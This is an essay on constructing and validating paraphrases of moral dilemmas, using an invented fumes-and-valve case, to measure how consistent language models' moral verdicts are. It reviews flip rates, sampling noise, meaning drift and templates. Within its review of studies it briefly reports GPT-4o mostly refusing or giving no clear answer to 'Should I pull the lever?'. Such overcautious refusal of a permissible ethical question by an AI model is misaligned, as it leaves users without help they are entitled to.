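# Constructing and validating meaning-preserving paraphrases of moral dilemmas

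## What a paraphrase test of moral judgment assumes

A paraphrase test measures how consistent a large language model's moral judgments are. A researcher describes a situation to the model and asks whether someone acted rightly, then rewords the description and asks again. If the answers differ, the researcher treats the difference as a flaw in the model. Consistency matters because people now bring everyday moral problems to these models, and two people who tell the same story in different words might get opposite advice.

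Researchers write these situations as vignettes. A vignette is a short written case that ends in a moral question, and a vignette in which serious considerations conflict is a moral dilemma. The following one, invented as an illustration, serves as the example throughout:

> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and will kill them. Mara can turn a valve that sends the fumes into another room, where one worker will die. She turns the valve. Was this permissible?

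### From one vignette to a flip rate

The researcher starts with one text, the base vignette, and makes paraphrases of it. Together these texts form a paraphrase set. She gives the model each text separately, so that no answer can influence the next, and records its verdict. A verdict is a model's or a person's judgment on a vignette, here either "permissible" or "not permissible". She counts a flip whenever the verdict on a paraphrase differs from the verdict on the base vignette. The flip rate is the share of these comparisons that end in a flip, and if it is high, she concludes that the model is inconsistent.

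Suppose that Mara's case has ten paraphrases, and that the model answers "permissible" to the base vignette and to eight of the ten. The flip rate is 20%. Now suppose that the eleven texts still split nine to two, but the base vignette is one of the two to which the model answers "not permissible". Nine of the ten paraphrases then differ from it, so the flip rate is 90%, although the model is no less consistent than before. Comparing every text with every other removes this dependence on the base vignette. A set of n texts gives n(n−1)/2 pairs, so eleven texts give 55, of which 9 × 2 = 18 disagree, or 33%, whichever text is the base. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took a simpler precaution in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They ran each base vignette three times and used the most common verdict as the reference.

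The researcher also has to read the verdict correctly, which can be difficult when models answer in free prose. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from rigid scoring, which marked a correct answer as wrong if it used an unexpected synonym. When a language model did the scoring instead, the variation shrank substantially. Moral answers are even harder to classify. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorted free-form replies into five categories of blame and agreed on 66.1% of them. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault. A test that asks for "permissible" or "not permissible" avoids most of this trouble, but it forces a choice on a model that might otherwise have hedged.

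### Consistency where no answer key exists

Graders usually compare a model's answers with a key. Nobody has an undisputed key for Mara's case, since people who have thought hard about such cases still disagree. The paraphrase test instead compares the model's answers to different wordings of the same case.

Researchers first developed the method to test factual knowledge, where answer keys exist. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had BERT and similar models fill in blanks in sentences. For example, a model had to name the network that *Seinfeld* "premiered on" and, in a separate sentence, the one it "originally aired on". They defined a model as consistent if it behaved the same way when the wording changed but the meaning did not, and they measured this separately from correctness. Across 31 relations like the one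 between a series and its network, the most consistent model gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of phrasings.

Accuracy and consistency are separate measures, so a model can score perfectly on one and badly on the other. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was right 23.1% of the time and consistent 100% of the time. Similarly, a model that answers "permissible" to every moral dilemma would never flip, but its judgments would be unreliable. A low flip rate is therefore poor evidence of good moral judgment. Only a high flip rate could be informative, and its interpretation depends on the texts.

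Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, took the step of dropping the key altogether. They had in mind models whose decisions humans cannot grade, and they stated the check in general form. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x. Let P be a relation among inputs that a human can verify, and Q a relation that must then hold among the true answers. A consistent model satisfies

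P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which. Paraphrase is the simplest case of this kind of check, because if two inputs describe the same thing, the outputs should agree. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 104 forecasting questions with three paraphrases each. They called a violation strong if the forecast probabilities for one event differed by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 30.8% of the questions and GPT-4 on 12.5%.

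Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, extended the idea to moral questions, reasoning that moral scenarios often lack answers that everyone agrees on. They built the Moral Consistency Corpus, a large collection of paraphrased moral questions, and used it to test eleven models. They concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even when we do not know it, so two conflicting outputs prove an error. In moral judgment that assumption is disputed, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat correctness there as undefined. A paraphrase test of moral judgment is arguably still valid, because it needs only the weaker principle that like cases deserve like verdicts.

 

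Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, find a form of that principle in three ethical traditions: the demand that moral rules apply universally, the stable ranking of outcomes, and integrity of character. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can still accept the principle. If we don't assume that there are moral truths, a flip shows that no single standard, applied to the facts of the case, could have produced both of the model's verdicts, but it does not prove that either verdict is false.

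### The premise that the texts are equivalent

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) states that a reliable system should satisfy f(x) = f(T(x)) for a meaning-preserving change T. This requirement applies only if T does preserve meaning. When the verdicts differ, either the model failed or the texts were not equivalent, so the researcher must rule out a difference in meaning before attributing the result to the model.

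Two moral vignettes are equivalent if they have the same morally relevant features, even if their rhythm, vocabulary and sentence order differ. A morally relevant feature is a fact that, if changed, could justify a different verdict, such as the number of people harmed or what the agent intended. Drift is an unintended change to such a feature, and a paraphrase is valid if it introduces no drift.

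Elazar and colleagues could use a looser standard. They worked with "quasi-paraphrases", which need not be strictly logically equivalent, because "premiered on" and "originally aired on" should be completed with the same network despite any slight difference in meaning. They still found faulty paraphrases in the automatically generated collection they drew from, and kept only the correct ones. Annotators later accepted 95.5% of a sample of the finished pairs. Those sentences were a few words long and each stated one fact, whereas a vignette states several facts, and a verdict may depend on any of them.

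The premise that paraphrases keep a scenario's content fixed can fail even in a study that states it outright. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three prompts for each combination of scenario and ethical tradition, and held that disagreement among the three could not come from changes in scenario content. In one scenario, "you" tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. One prompt says that by lying you violate a duty to tell the truth. Another says that if you tell her the truth you put a rule above your duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to the lie in the first and to the truth in the second, so a consistent judge who approves of the lie should answer yes and then no. The study looked for logical conflicts between the models' full replies rather than flipped verdicts, so the reversal need not produce a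 conflict every time. But this scenario had the study's highest conflict rate, 78% (seven of nine pairs of replies), and the prompts could account for some unknown part of it.

### Three sources of a flip

A flip can come from random sampling, from the model's reaction to wording, or from drift.

A language model composes its reply piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so it can answer "permissible" on one run and "not permissible" on another, even when the text is the same. Rerun disagreement is how often a model gives conflicting answers to exactly the same text. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but setting it to zero does not always remove the variation, as Fluri and colleagues noted of OpenAI's models. When they asked the same forecasting question four times, chance accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found.

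The test is meant to detect a model's reaction to wording. Fluri and colleagues give a clear example from law, using a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the classifier weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, although the researchers had checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same.

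Drift belongs to the texts. Two invented paraphrases of Mara's case show how differently a flip reads when drift is present. Here is a harmless one:

> Poisonous fumes are moving towards a room with four workers in it and will kill them. Mara can turn a valve that sends the fumes into a different room, where one worker will die. She turns it. Was that permissible?

The paraphrase keeps the deaths, their certainty, Mara's act and her alternatives the same. If the model's verdict on her act is "permissible" for the base vignette and "impermissible" for the paraphrase, drift in meaning is not a plausible explanation, so the cause is either chance or wording. Running both texts repeatedly helps to tell which. If only 12 of 20 runs of the base vignette return "permissible", the model was already close to undecided, and a single flip is weak evidence of inconsistency. If all 20 runs of the base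 vignette return "permissible" and none of 20 runs of the paraphrase do, the wording changed the verdict, and the model is inconsistent.

The other paraphrase changes a single word:

> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and could kill them. Mara can turn a valve that sends the fumes into another room, where one worker will die. She turns the valve. Was this permissible?

Mara now trades a possible loss of four lives for the certain loss of one. Suppose the fumes kill all four people with probability p and otherwise kill no one. Leaving the valve alone then leads to 4p deaths on average and turning it leads to one, so turning it saves lives on average only if p is above one quarter. "Could" is compatible with any p above zero, so even a judge who only counts expected deaths may approve of Mara in the base vignette and condemn her here. A flip between these texts may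 therefore reflect accurate reading, and rerunning them a hundred times would only confirm that the flip is stable. If the verdict doesn't flip, the model may have interpreted "could" as "very probably", or it may have missed the change. Drift in meaning can thus make a model look inconsistent because it read accurately, or consistent because it missed the change. The amount of rewording doesn't reveal this drift, since the harmless paraphrase departs further from the original text than the harmful one does.

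It is often hard to tell how much each of these sources contributes to a published flip rate. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrases. Each model gave the same verdict on nine or all ten pairs, with its reasoning mode on or off. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The models also changed their verdicts across three identical runs on up to 7 of 100 scenarios, and no independent panel had validated the texts, so one flip in ten pairs could have come from any of the three sources.

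Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used far more data. They gave four somewhat older models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, produced a flip rate of 7.5%. Rerun disagreement ranged from about 4% to 13% depending on the model, so chance could explain much of that flip rate, though the models differed. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, compared with a rerun disagreement of 3.9%. Retelling the dilemma from another point of view produced a flip rate of 24.3%, well above what chance could explain.

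The remaining explanations are wording and drift. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read the result mainly as a reaction to narrative form, with the underlying conflict held constant. But they concede that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter who seems to be acting, how prominent an intention is and how close the people seem, all of which can be morally relevant. In a dilemma about body image, one of their surface edits removed the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Whether that counts against the models depends on whether those details bore on who was at fault.

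## Which features of a dilemma have to stay the same

One paraphrase of Mara's case changed the dilemma by replacing "will" with "could", while another reworded nearly every sentence and preserved it. To tell such changes apart before running a test, a researcher needs a standard of equivalence. Three standards are easy to confuse. Two texts are literally equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, morally equivalent if they share every morally relevant feature, and response-equivalent if people judge them alike.

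### How the three standards come apart

If a paraphrase renames Mara as Nora and replaces the valve with a lever, it is no longer true in the same circumstances as the original, but hardly anyone would think the change could justify a different verdict. The two texts are morally equivalent but not literally equivalent, and a researcher who insisted on literal equivalence would reject many usable paraphrases.

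Two texts can also be literally equivalent without being morally equivalent. One version of the case might end "Mara turned the valve and the worker died", and another "The worker died and Mara turned the valve". In elementary logic "A and B" is true whenever "B and A" is, so the endings are literally equivalent. But readers usually take the order of the clauses for the order of events, so the second ending suggests that the worker was already dead when Mara turned the valve and that she did not cause the death. Some linguists would count the order of events as part of the literal meaning, in which case the endings are not literally equivalent. Either way, the researcher has to check what readers will infer from a text as well as what it strictly states.

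People can respond differently to two wordings of a dilemma even when every fact stays the same. "Was it permissible for Mara to save the four workers?" and "Was it permissible for Mara to kill the one worker?" are both about Mara turning the valve. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) reports earlier experiments in which people leaned towards action when the wording emphasised saving and towards inaction when it mentioned killing.

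Conversely, responses may stay the same while a relevant fact changes. Most people who would let Mara sacrifice one worker to save four would presumably also let her do it to save five, but the number of lives at stake is morally relevant if anything is. Similarly, many philosophers distinguish harmful acts from harmful omissions, but *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that 100 participants judged mildly harmful acts no more harshly than mildly harmful omissions.

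A paraphrase test needs paraphrases that are morally equivalent to the original, and human judgments alone can't establish this. A researcher who discards every paraphrase that changes people's judgments also discards the rewordings that expose human framing effects, so she can no longer test whether models share those effects. A paraphrase can also change an important fact without changing people's judgments. Still, a large shift in judgments is a good reason to reread both texts for changes in meaning.

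### Most paraphrases are only approximately equivalent

Linguists do not usually require paraphrases to be literally equivalent. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define quasi-paraphrases as phrases or sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They deliberately ignore differences in connotation, the speaker's evaluation and modality (how possible, certain or necessary something is). For example, in a sentence saying that a school's buses "seat" 40 students, they accept "cram in" or "might accommodate" as a substitute for "seat".

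They identified 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. For nearly every operation they altered ten ordinary sentences and asked two annotators whether the result was a paraphrase. Several operations with high acceptance rates would damage Mara's case:

| Operation | Accepted as paraphrase | Applied to Mara's case | Feature that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number | 95% | "four workers" becomes "about five workers" | Number harmed |
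| Change of modality | 80% | "will kill them" becomes "could kill them" | Probability |
| General word for a specific one | 80% | "will kill them" becomes "will harm them" | Severity |
| Possible effect for an event | 70% | "drifting towards a room" becomes "filling a room" | Alternatives, because less time is left |
| Device for its user, or the reverse | 30% | "She turns the valve" becomes "The valve turns" | Who acts |

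The percentages are rough because there were only ten sentences per operation, but the annotators accepted four out of five changes of modality. Their judgment was reasonable, since the difference between "seat" and "might accommodate" rarely matters in a sentence about school buses. Changes of modality made up at most 1% of the changes in the two paraphrase collections that Bhagat and Hovy sampled. Synonyms were far more common, but they can also change the meaning, since Bhagat and Hovy's category allows "slim" to become "skinny".

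They conclude that the useful kinds of paraphrase probably depend on the application. For moral dilemmas, an instruction to "keep the meaning" is therefore too vague, whether a person or a program does the rewriting. The researcher has to specify which parts of the meaning must stay the same.

### A feature list for Mara's case

A feature list makes moral equivalence something that a researcher can check line by line. For the base vignette it could look like this:

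| Feature | In the base vignette | A rewording that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Mara, apparently on her own initiative | "On her manager's orders, she turns the valve." |
| Act or omission | Act | "She lets an automatic valve turn." |
| Number harmed | One if she turns the valve, four if she does not | "several workers" |
| Severity | Death in either room | "one worker will fall ill" |
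| Probability | Certain in either room | "one worker will probably die" |
| Means or side effect | Side effect | "The worker's death triggers the alarm that saves the four." |
| Alternatives | Turn the valve or leave it | "Instead of sounding the alarm, she turns the valve." |
| Consent | No information | "where one volunteer will die" |
| Knowledge | No information | "where, unknown to her, one worker will die" |
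| Relationships | No information | "where her brother will die" |

The last three entries matter even though the base vignette doesn't mention them. Readers fill such gaps, and will probably assume that Mara knows about the worker in the other room and that this worker has not volunteered to die. A paraphrase should leave the gaps unfilled. Stating what readers already assume may do little harm. Christensen and colleagues gave half of their 43 participants questions that spelled out how the victim would die as a side effect, and found no difference in judgment between the halves, though with about twenty people in each group they could easily have missed a modest effect. But an addition that contradicts what readers assume, such as "unknown to her", clearly creates a new case.

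Knowledge also needs its own entry, separate from probability, because a death can be certain while Mara is unaware of it. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of ways to measure moral decisions, describes an experiment in which Fleischhut and colleagues asked some people for a decision before the outcome was known and told others what had happened. A paraphrase that puts Mara's story in the past tense, so that one worker "died", can give readers the same hindsight as the second group.

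The distinction between means and side effect is harder to check, because it depends on the causal story rather than on any single word. Christensen and colleagues break that story into five questions. What does the agent do? With what intention? Does the victim die directly from the action or through an independent mechanism? How does the victim die? Why do the others survive? Mara turns a valve in order to get the fumes away from the four. The fumes flow into the other room, and the worker there dies from breathing them. The four survive because the fumes no longer reach them, and they would have survived even if the other room had been empty. The death is therefore a side effect. Here is an invented version in which it is a means:

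> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and will kill them. Mara can turn a valve that sends a little of the fumes into another room, where one worker will die. The worker's death will trigger an alarm that seals the leak and saves the four. She turns the valve. Was this permissible?

Mara makes the same movement, and the same number of people live and die. But now the four survive because the worker dies, and the plan would fail if the room were empty. The doctrine of double effect permits some harms as side effects but not as means, so it could justify a different verdict here.

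### Design parameters from moral psychology

Christensen and colleagues developed these questions while repairing a widely used set of moral dilemmas that nobody had validated. Their revised set has 46 dilemmas, all about killing one person to save more. They controlled four factors, drawing on an earlier review by Christensen and Gomila (2012). Intentionality is their name for the difference between means and side effect. The other three would each add a line to Mara's list:

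- Personal force: does the agent carry out the harm herself, or only start a process that causes it? Mara only starts one.
- Benefit recipient: does the agent save her own life too? Mara does not appear to be in danger.
- Evitability: would the victim have died anyway? The one worker would have lived.

They also removed background differences that could make a victim seem to deserve death. In one older dilemma, the reader plays an inspector who suspects that a nuclear plant is unsafe and must decide whether to push the plant's foreman into the fuel rods to prevent a disaster. The suspicion made the foreman look partly responsible, so they deleted it. Calling the one worker "the technician who caused the leak" would be an equivalent mistake in Mara's case. They deleted the promise that "nobody will ever find out" from two other dilemmas because it could lead people to confuse moral judgment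 with fear of punishment.

The final question also has to stay the same. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the same acts more severely when asked whether they were "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when asked whether they were "forbidden" or "blameworthy". If in some paraphrases of Mara's case the question is whether she acted permissibly, and in others whether she is to blame, the answers may differ for good reason, since someone can act wrongly and still have an excuse.

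To validate the set, Christensen and colleagues asked the 43 participants, all students, how willing they would be to carry out each killing on a scale from 1 to 7. All four factors affected the ratings, but the size of each effect often depended on the other factors. When the agent did the harm herself, average willingness was 4.33 if the death was a side effect and 3.81 if it was a means. When she only started a process, the averages were 4.77 and 4.66, which was not a reliable difference. However, the gap between side effect and means was large in dilemmas where the victim would otherwise have lived, and also in those where the agent saved only others. Mara's dilemma fits both of these descriptions, but she also only starts a process by turning a valve, so the averages don't show how much changing the death from a side effect to a means would matter in her case. Christensen and colleagues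 also acknowledge that one of their sixteen combinations of factors contains a single dilemma, so its result may reflect that story alone. A researcher can't use such data to decide in general which features are safe to change.

### Moral theories disagree about what is relevant

Even a complete feature list leaves a harder problem, because moral theories disagree about which changes could justify a different verdict. Consider this invented version of Mara's case:

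> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and would kill them, but an automatic valve is about to send the fumes into another room, where one worker will die. Mara can stop the valve. She leaves it alone. Was this permissible?

One worker dies and four live, as in the base vignette. A strict consequentialist, who judges conduct only by its outcomes, will expect the rewording to get the same verdict. A deontologist, who thinks some duties and prohibitions hold regardless of the overall outcome, may consider it a new case, because Mara kills someone in the base vignette but only lets someone die in this one. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that this difference matters morally. Psychologists have built experiments on it. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios for *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, each with three endings in which the protagonist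 causes harm by acting, allows harm by not acting, or brings about no harm.

If a model classifies Mara's act as impermissible and her omission as permissible, a consequentialist will see an inconsistency where a deontologist sees a legitimate distinction between acting and failing to act. Comparing the wording of the two texts cannot show which view is right.

The disagreement extends to features that seem clearly relevant, such as the number of people saved. Christensen and colleagues point out that this number is irrelevant to a purely deontological judge. Such a judge could regard changing four workers to forty as a harmless paraphrase, while a consequentialist would see a much stronger reason to turn the valve.

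In *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, Klenk (2021) states that moral relevance is relative to a moral theory. He used a narrower criterion for his review of 53 articles. A factor counts as "situational" if varying it does not change which option is utilitarian (roughly, the one that serves the greater good) and which is deontological. The wording of a dilemma meets this criterion, and so does whether someone pushes a person or pulls a switch. Klenk found 36 such factors that influence people's judgments, with an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, although the pattern of results suggests that some studies with weak effects went unpublished.

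Klenk's criterion is too weak for paraphrases, because it would allow any rewording that keeps the same option utilitarian. Turning the valve is the utilitarian option whether the worker's death is a side effect or a means, so the criterion would allow a change that many deontologists consider decisive. Klenk mentions critics who argue that some of the factors in this research may be morally relevant.

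### What to hold fixed when theories conflict

A cautious researcher can hold fixed every feature that matters under any serious moral theory. If the model's verdict still changes between paraphrases, and she has ruled out chance, the change counts against the model whichever of those theories is correct. But she can then vary only vocabulary, sentence order and incidental details, and a test limited to these may miss inconsistencies that appear when people retell a problem more freely. She also has to decide which theories are serious. Philosophers called particularists think that almost any fact can matter morally in the right setting, and a list that satisfied them would leave almost nothing to vary.

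She can instead declare one theory. Under strict consequentialism, the list for Mara's case shrinks to the number, severity and probability of harms under each alternative. This allows many more rewordings, including the automatic valve, and makes the assumption behind the flip rate explicit. But the flip rate then partly measures agreement with the chosen theory, so a model that consistently applied the doctrine of doing and allowing would look unreliable.

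The remaining option is to report results by feature. Suppose that a researcher has 20 rewordings of Mara's case and tests two invented models. Model A calls Mara's act impermissible but excuses her whenever she leaves an automatic valve alone. Model B flips here and there:

| Rewordings | Flips by model A | Flips by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 that keep every listed feature | 0 | 3 |
| 5 that turn the act into an omission | 5 | 1 |
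| 3 that turn the side effect into a means | 0 | 1 |
| All 20 | 5 (25%) | 5 (25%) |

A researcher who declares strict consequentialism counts all 20 rewordings and gets a flip rate of 25% for both models. If she instead holds every listed feature fixed, only the first row counts, and the flip rates are 0% for model A and 25% for model B. The full table also shows why the models differ, since model A's answers follow a recognisable principle about omissions, whereas model B's have no obvious pattern.

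Psychologists use the CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review in *Beyond Trolleyology*, to estimate separately how sensitive people are to consequences and to moral norms, and how much they prefer inaction in general. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took a comparable approach with 22 language models. They kept the available actions, the number of agents and the core outcomes the same, and either stated the benefit of breaking a moral rule more explicitly, described suffering more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Most of the models reacted most strongly to the explicit benefit, while the 132 people in a small survey reacted most strongly to the closer relationship, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

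Reporting by feature, however, requires many more texts for each row, because a result like Model B's one flip in three rewordings is almost worthless as evidence. Features also interact, as they did for Christensen and colleagues, whose four factors with two values each gave sixteen combinations. Ten two-valued features would give 1,024. Some readers will also want a single number, which this kind of table does not provide.

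The most defensible compromise is to calculate the flip rate only from rewordings that preserve every feature on the list, and to report disputed changes in separate rows. For the two invented models, the published flip rates would be 0% and 25%. Model A's five reversals on omissions would appear in a separate row, where a consequentialist reader could still count them as errors.

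## Variants written by hand or from templates

A researcher who reports flips feature by feature needs many rewordings for each row of her table. She can write them one at a time, or she can build a template and let a program produce them. A template consists of fixed sentences with slots in them, a list of permitted fillers for each slot, and rules that exclude bad combinations. Here is an invented one for Mara's case:

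> {Toxic} fumes are {drifting} towards a room with four {workers} and will kill them. {Mara} can {turn a valve} that sends the fumes into another room, where one {worker} will die. She {turns the valve}. Was {this} permissible?

| Slot | Permitted fillers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes | toxic, poisonous | None |
| Movement | drifting, moving, flowing | None |
| People | workers, employees | Same noun for both rooms |
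| Name | Mara, Nora, Ruth, Elena | Women's names only, because of "she" |
| Device | turn a valve, pull a lever, press a button | Same device in both sentences |
| Question | this, that | None |

Multiplying the numbers of fillers gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 variants, including the base vignette. The people and the device each appear twice in the text, so a program that filled every gap independently would produce 2 × 3 × 2² × 4 × 3² × 2 = 1,728 texts, and five out of six would break a rule. In some, Mara can turn a valve but then presses a button, and the reader never learns what the button does. In others, four workers are in one room and an employee is in the other, which hints at a difference in status.

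The template gives the researcher tight control over the feature list. "Will kill them" is part of a fixed sentence, so "will" cannot become "could" in any variant. She can check the fixed sentences and the 16 fillers once, and then she only needs to read a sample of the finished texts.

But all 288 texts have the same four sentences in the same order, so they cover very few of the ways people might tell the story. The flip rate also depends on how many fillers the researcher lists. Suppose a model answers "permissible" unless Mara presses a button. It flips on 96 of the 287 paraphrases, or 33%. If the researcher adds a fourth device to which the model doesn't react, it flips on 96 of 383, or 25%, although the model is the same. Changing one slot at a time avoids most of this confusion. It takes only ten paraphrases, and the single flip identifies the button as the cause. However, this method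 misses reactions to particular combinations of fillers.

### Templates that vary the story

Fränken and colleagues instead used templates to change morally relevant features deliberately. Their benchmark, OffTheRails, starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the harm is a means, one arrow runs from the agent's action to the harm and another from the harm to the good outcome. If it is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. The harm is inevitable if an outside cause also has an arrow to it, and avoidable otherwise. The agent either causes the harm by acting or fails to prevent it. These three choices give eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios give 400 items.

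To turn the graph into text, Fränken and colleagues used a prompt template to ask GPT-4 for an action, the good it does, the harm it requires, a second cause of that harm that the agent could prevent, and a third cause that nobody could prevent. A program then combined these pieces. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both in one reply, so the researchers requested them separately and derived the other versions from the results. Only the first stage needed human supervision.

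In one scenario Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park, which would temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the inevitable version, a city mandate would temporarily deprive them of the park anyway. In the omission version, Noor's colleague renovates the park and Noor does not prevent it. This version adds a second agent as well as an omission, and Fränken and colleagues suggest that the extra agent may be one reason they found no clear difference between acts and omissions.

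The label "means" is doubtful in this scenario too. In the version of Mara's case where the one worker's death is a means, the rescue would fail if the other room were empty. Noor's renovation would succeed even if nobody ever used the park, so the residents' loss looks like a side effect, although the text introduces it with "As a means to". The template ensures only that the phrase appears, so someone still has to check that the story fits it.

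Fränken and colleagues collected human ratings for ten of the 50 scenarios. First, 80 people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, and they rated the harms meant to be severe as worse than the mild ones. Then 100 people judged permissibility and intention in 80 items with mild outcomes, with 20 ratings per item. They considered harm more intended and slightly less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, so they probably recognized the contrast on average. The ratings did not cover the other 320 items.

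The stories also read as if they were assembled from parts. They include the statement that Noor "faces a moral dilemma" and the phrase "the temporary deprivation of the recreational space", and they repeat her name in almost every sentence. A model may treat such a text as a test item and answer it differently than it would answer a message from someone who wants advice.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar generator for models that process images as well as text. Three two-valued variables give eight versions of each dilemma, and further slots set the characters' species, race, profession and age. Both projects aim to find out which factors influence a model's judgments. The eight versions are therefore not paraphrases, and disagreements among them belong in the separate rows for disputed features.

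### Templates that vary the question

Templates can also vary how the researcher asks for a verdict while keeping the story the same. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. They asked for a choice in three ways: by giving the letter of an action labelled A or B, by repeating the action the model would take, and by answering yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. They presented each question form with the actions in both orders, which made six forms per scenario.

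Instead of counting flips, they compared probabilities. Let p_z be the model's distribution over the two actions under question form z, estimated from five or ten replies, and let p̄ be the average of the six distributions. Their measure of consistency is

1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a model always picks the first action under three forms and always the second under the other three, each p_z is one bit away from the average and the consistency is 0. If it always picks the first action under five forms and always the second under the sixth, the consistency is about 0.35, still well below the 0.6 that Scherrer and colleagues used as a threshold. But a model that tosses a coin under every form scores a perfect 1, because its distribution never changes. They therefore reported the model's average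 uncertainty as well. A flip rate would treat the coin-tossing model very differently, since about half of its verdicts would disagree.

Three small OpenAI models, now obsolete like the others tested, were confident under each question form but inconsistent across forms, even in scenarios where one action was clearly better. After reading the replies, Scherrer and colleagues traced the inconsistency to the order of the actions and to differences between the three ways of asking. They treated the six forms as equivalent in meaning, but the forms may not be. "Which of the following would you do?" asks for a choice, while "Do you prefer" may ask only for an inclination, and someone who finds a wallet can prefer to keep it and still hand it in.

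Oh and Demberg (2025) tested more variations in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. Their dilemmas come from a template in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it either continues ahead or swerves. Slots in the template determine who dies in each case, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing on a red signal. Takemoto built the original generator, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) have since run the same kind of test on 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*.

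Oh and Demberg asked which of two cases was better and put the question in eight formats:

- the original
- the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" swapped
- the two cases swapped
- double bars between the parts of the prompt
- triple hash signs between them
- the instruction to answer in one word turned into a question
- a "personal" wording, which asked which case was "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving"
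- an added order never to start the reply with "I", meant to prevent refusals

Oh and Demberg repeated all eight prompts with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", making 16 prompts per dilemma. Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the four models they compared in this way. On average it changed 16% of its answers with the "Case" labels and 25% with the letters, and it gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they ran the models at a temperature of 0.6.

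They also used a control that other researchers could copy. In each control text, one case kills people and the other spares them, so there is a correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B chose it 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, so it could usually follow the instructions. However, it was right under all 16 prompts for only 65% of these easy texts, so the format alone probably explains part of its inconsistency on the dilemmas.

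Swapping can identify the cause of a flip. When Oh and Demberg swapped the labels, Mistral 7B changed 10% of its answers, but when they swapped the cases, it changed 78%. They attribute this to a preference for one label. That preference should also have produced many changes when they swapped the labels, so a preference for the case in a certain position seems to fit the numbers better.

The "personal" wording is the weakest paraphrase of the eight, since what is better for autonomous driving may not be better for "you". It flipped Llama 3.1 70B's answer in 31% of about a thousand dilemmas that differed only in whether people or pets would die, compared with 4% to 7% for the separators, the question mark and the order about "I". The model most likely answered a different question, in which case these flips shouldn't count as inconsistency.

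Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found a much larger effect of this kind with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. When he asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes in 14% of 100 runs and otherwise mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When he asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it said yes in 99%. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered the refusals. He calls the reformulations semantically equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. In a second dilemma, where the only way to save the others is to push a person off a bridge, GPT-4o-mini called pushing permissible in 92% of runs but said that one should push in only 7%. Those answers are compatible, although Himmelreich doubts that this model's answers mean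 much. He also found that GPT-4o had said yes to the "Should I" question in 30% of runs nine days earlier, with the same prompt and model version, so it is safer to run all variants in one session.

A template can have a fault that is not visible in any single text. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's generator did not distribute the fillers evenly between the two case labels. In the dilemmas that set a larger group against a smaller one, the option that favoured the larger group was "Case 1" in 75% of the texts. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour larger groups. Oh and Demberg rewrote the code so that each filler was equally likely to appear in either case.

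### Variants written by hand

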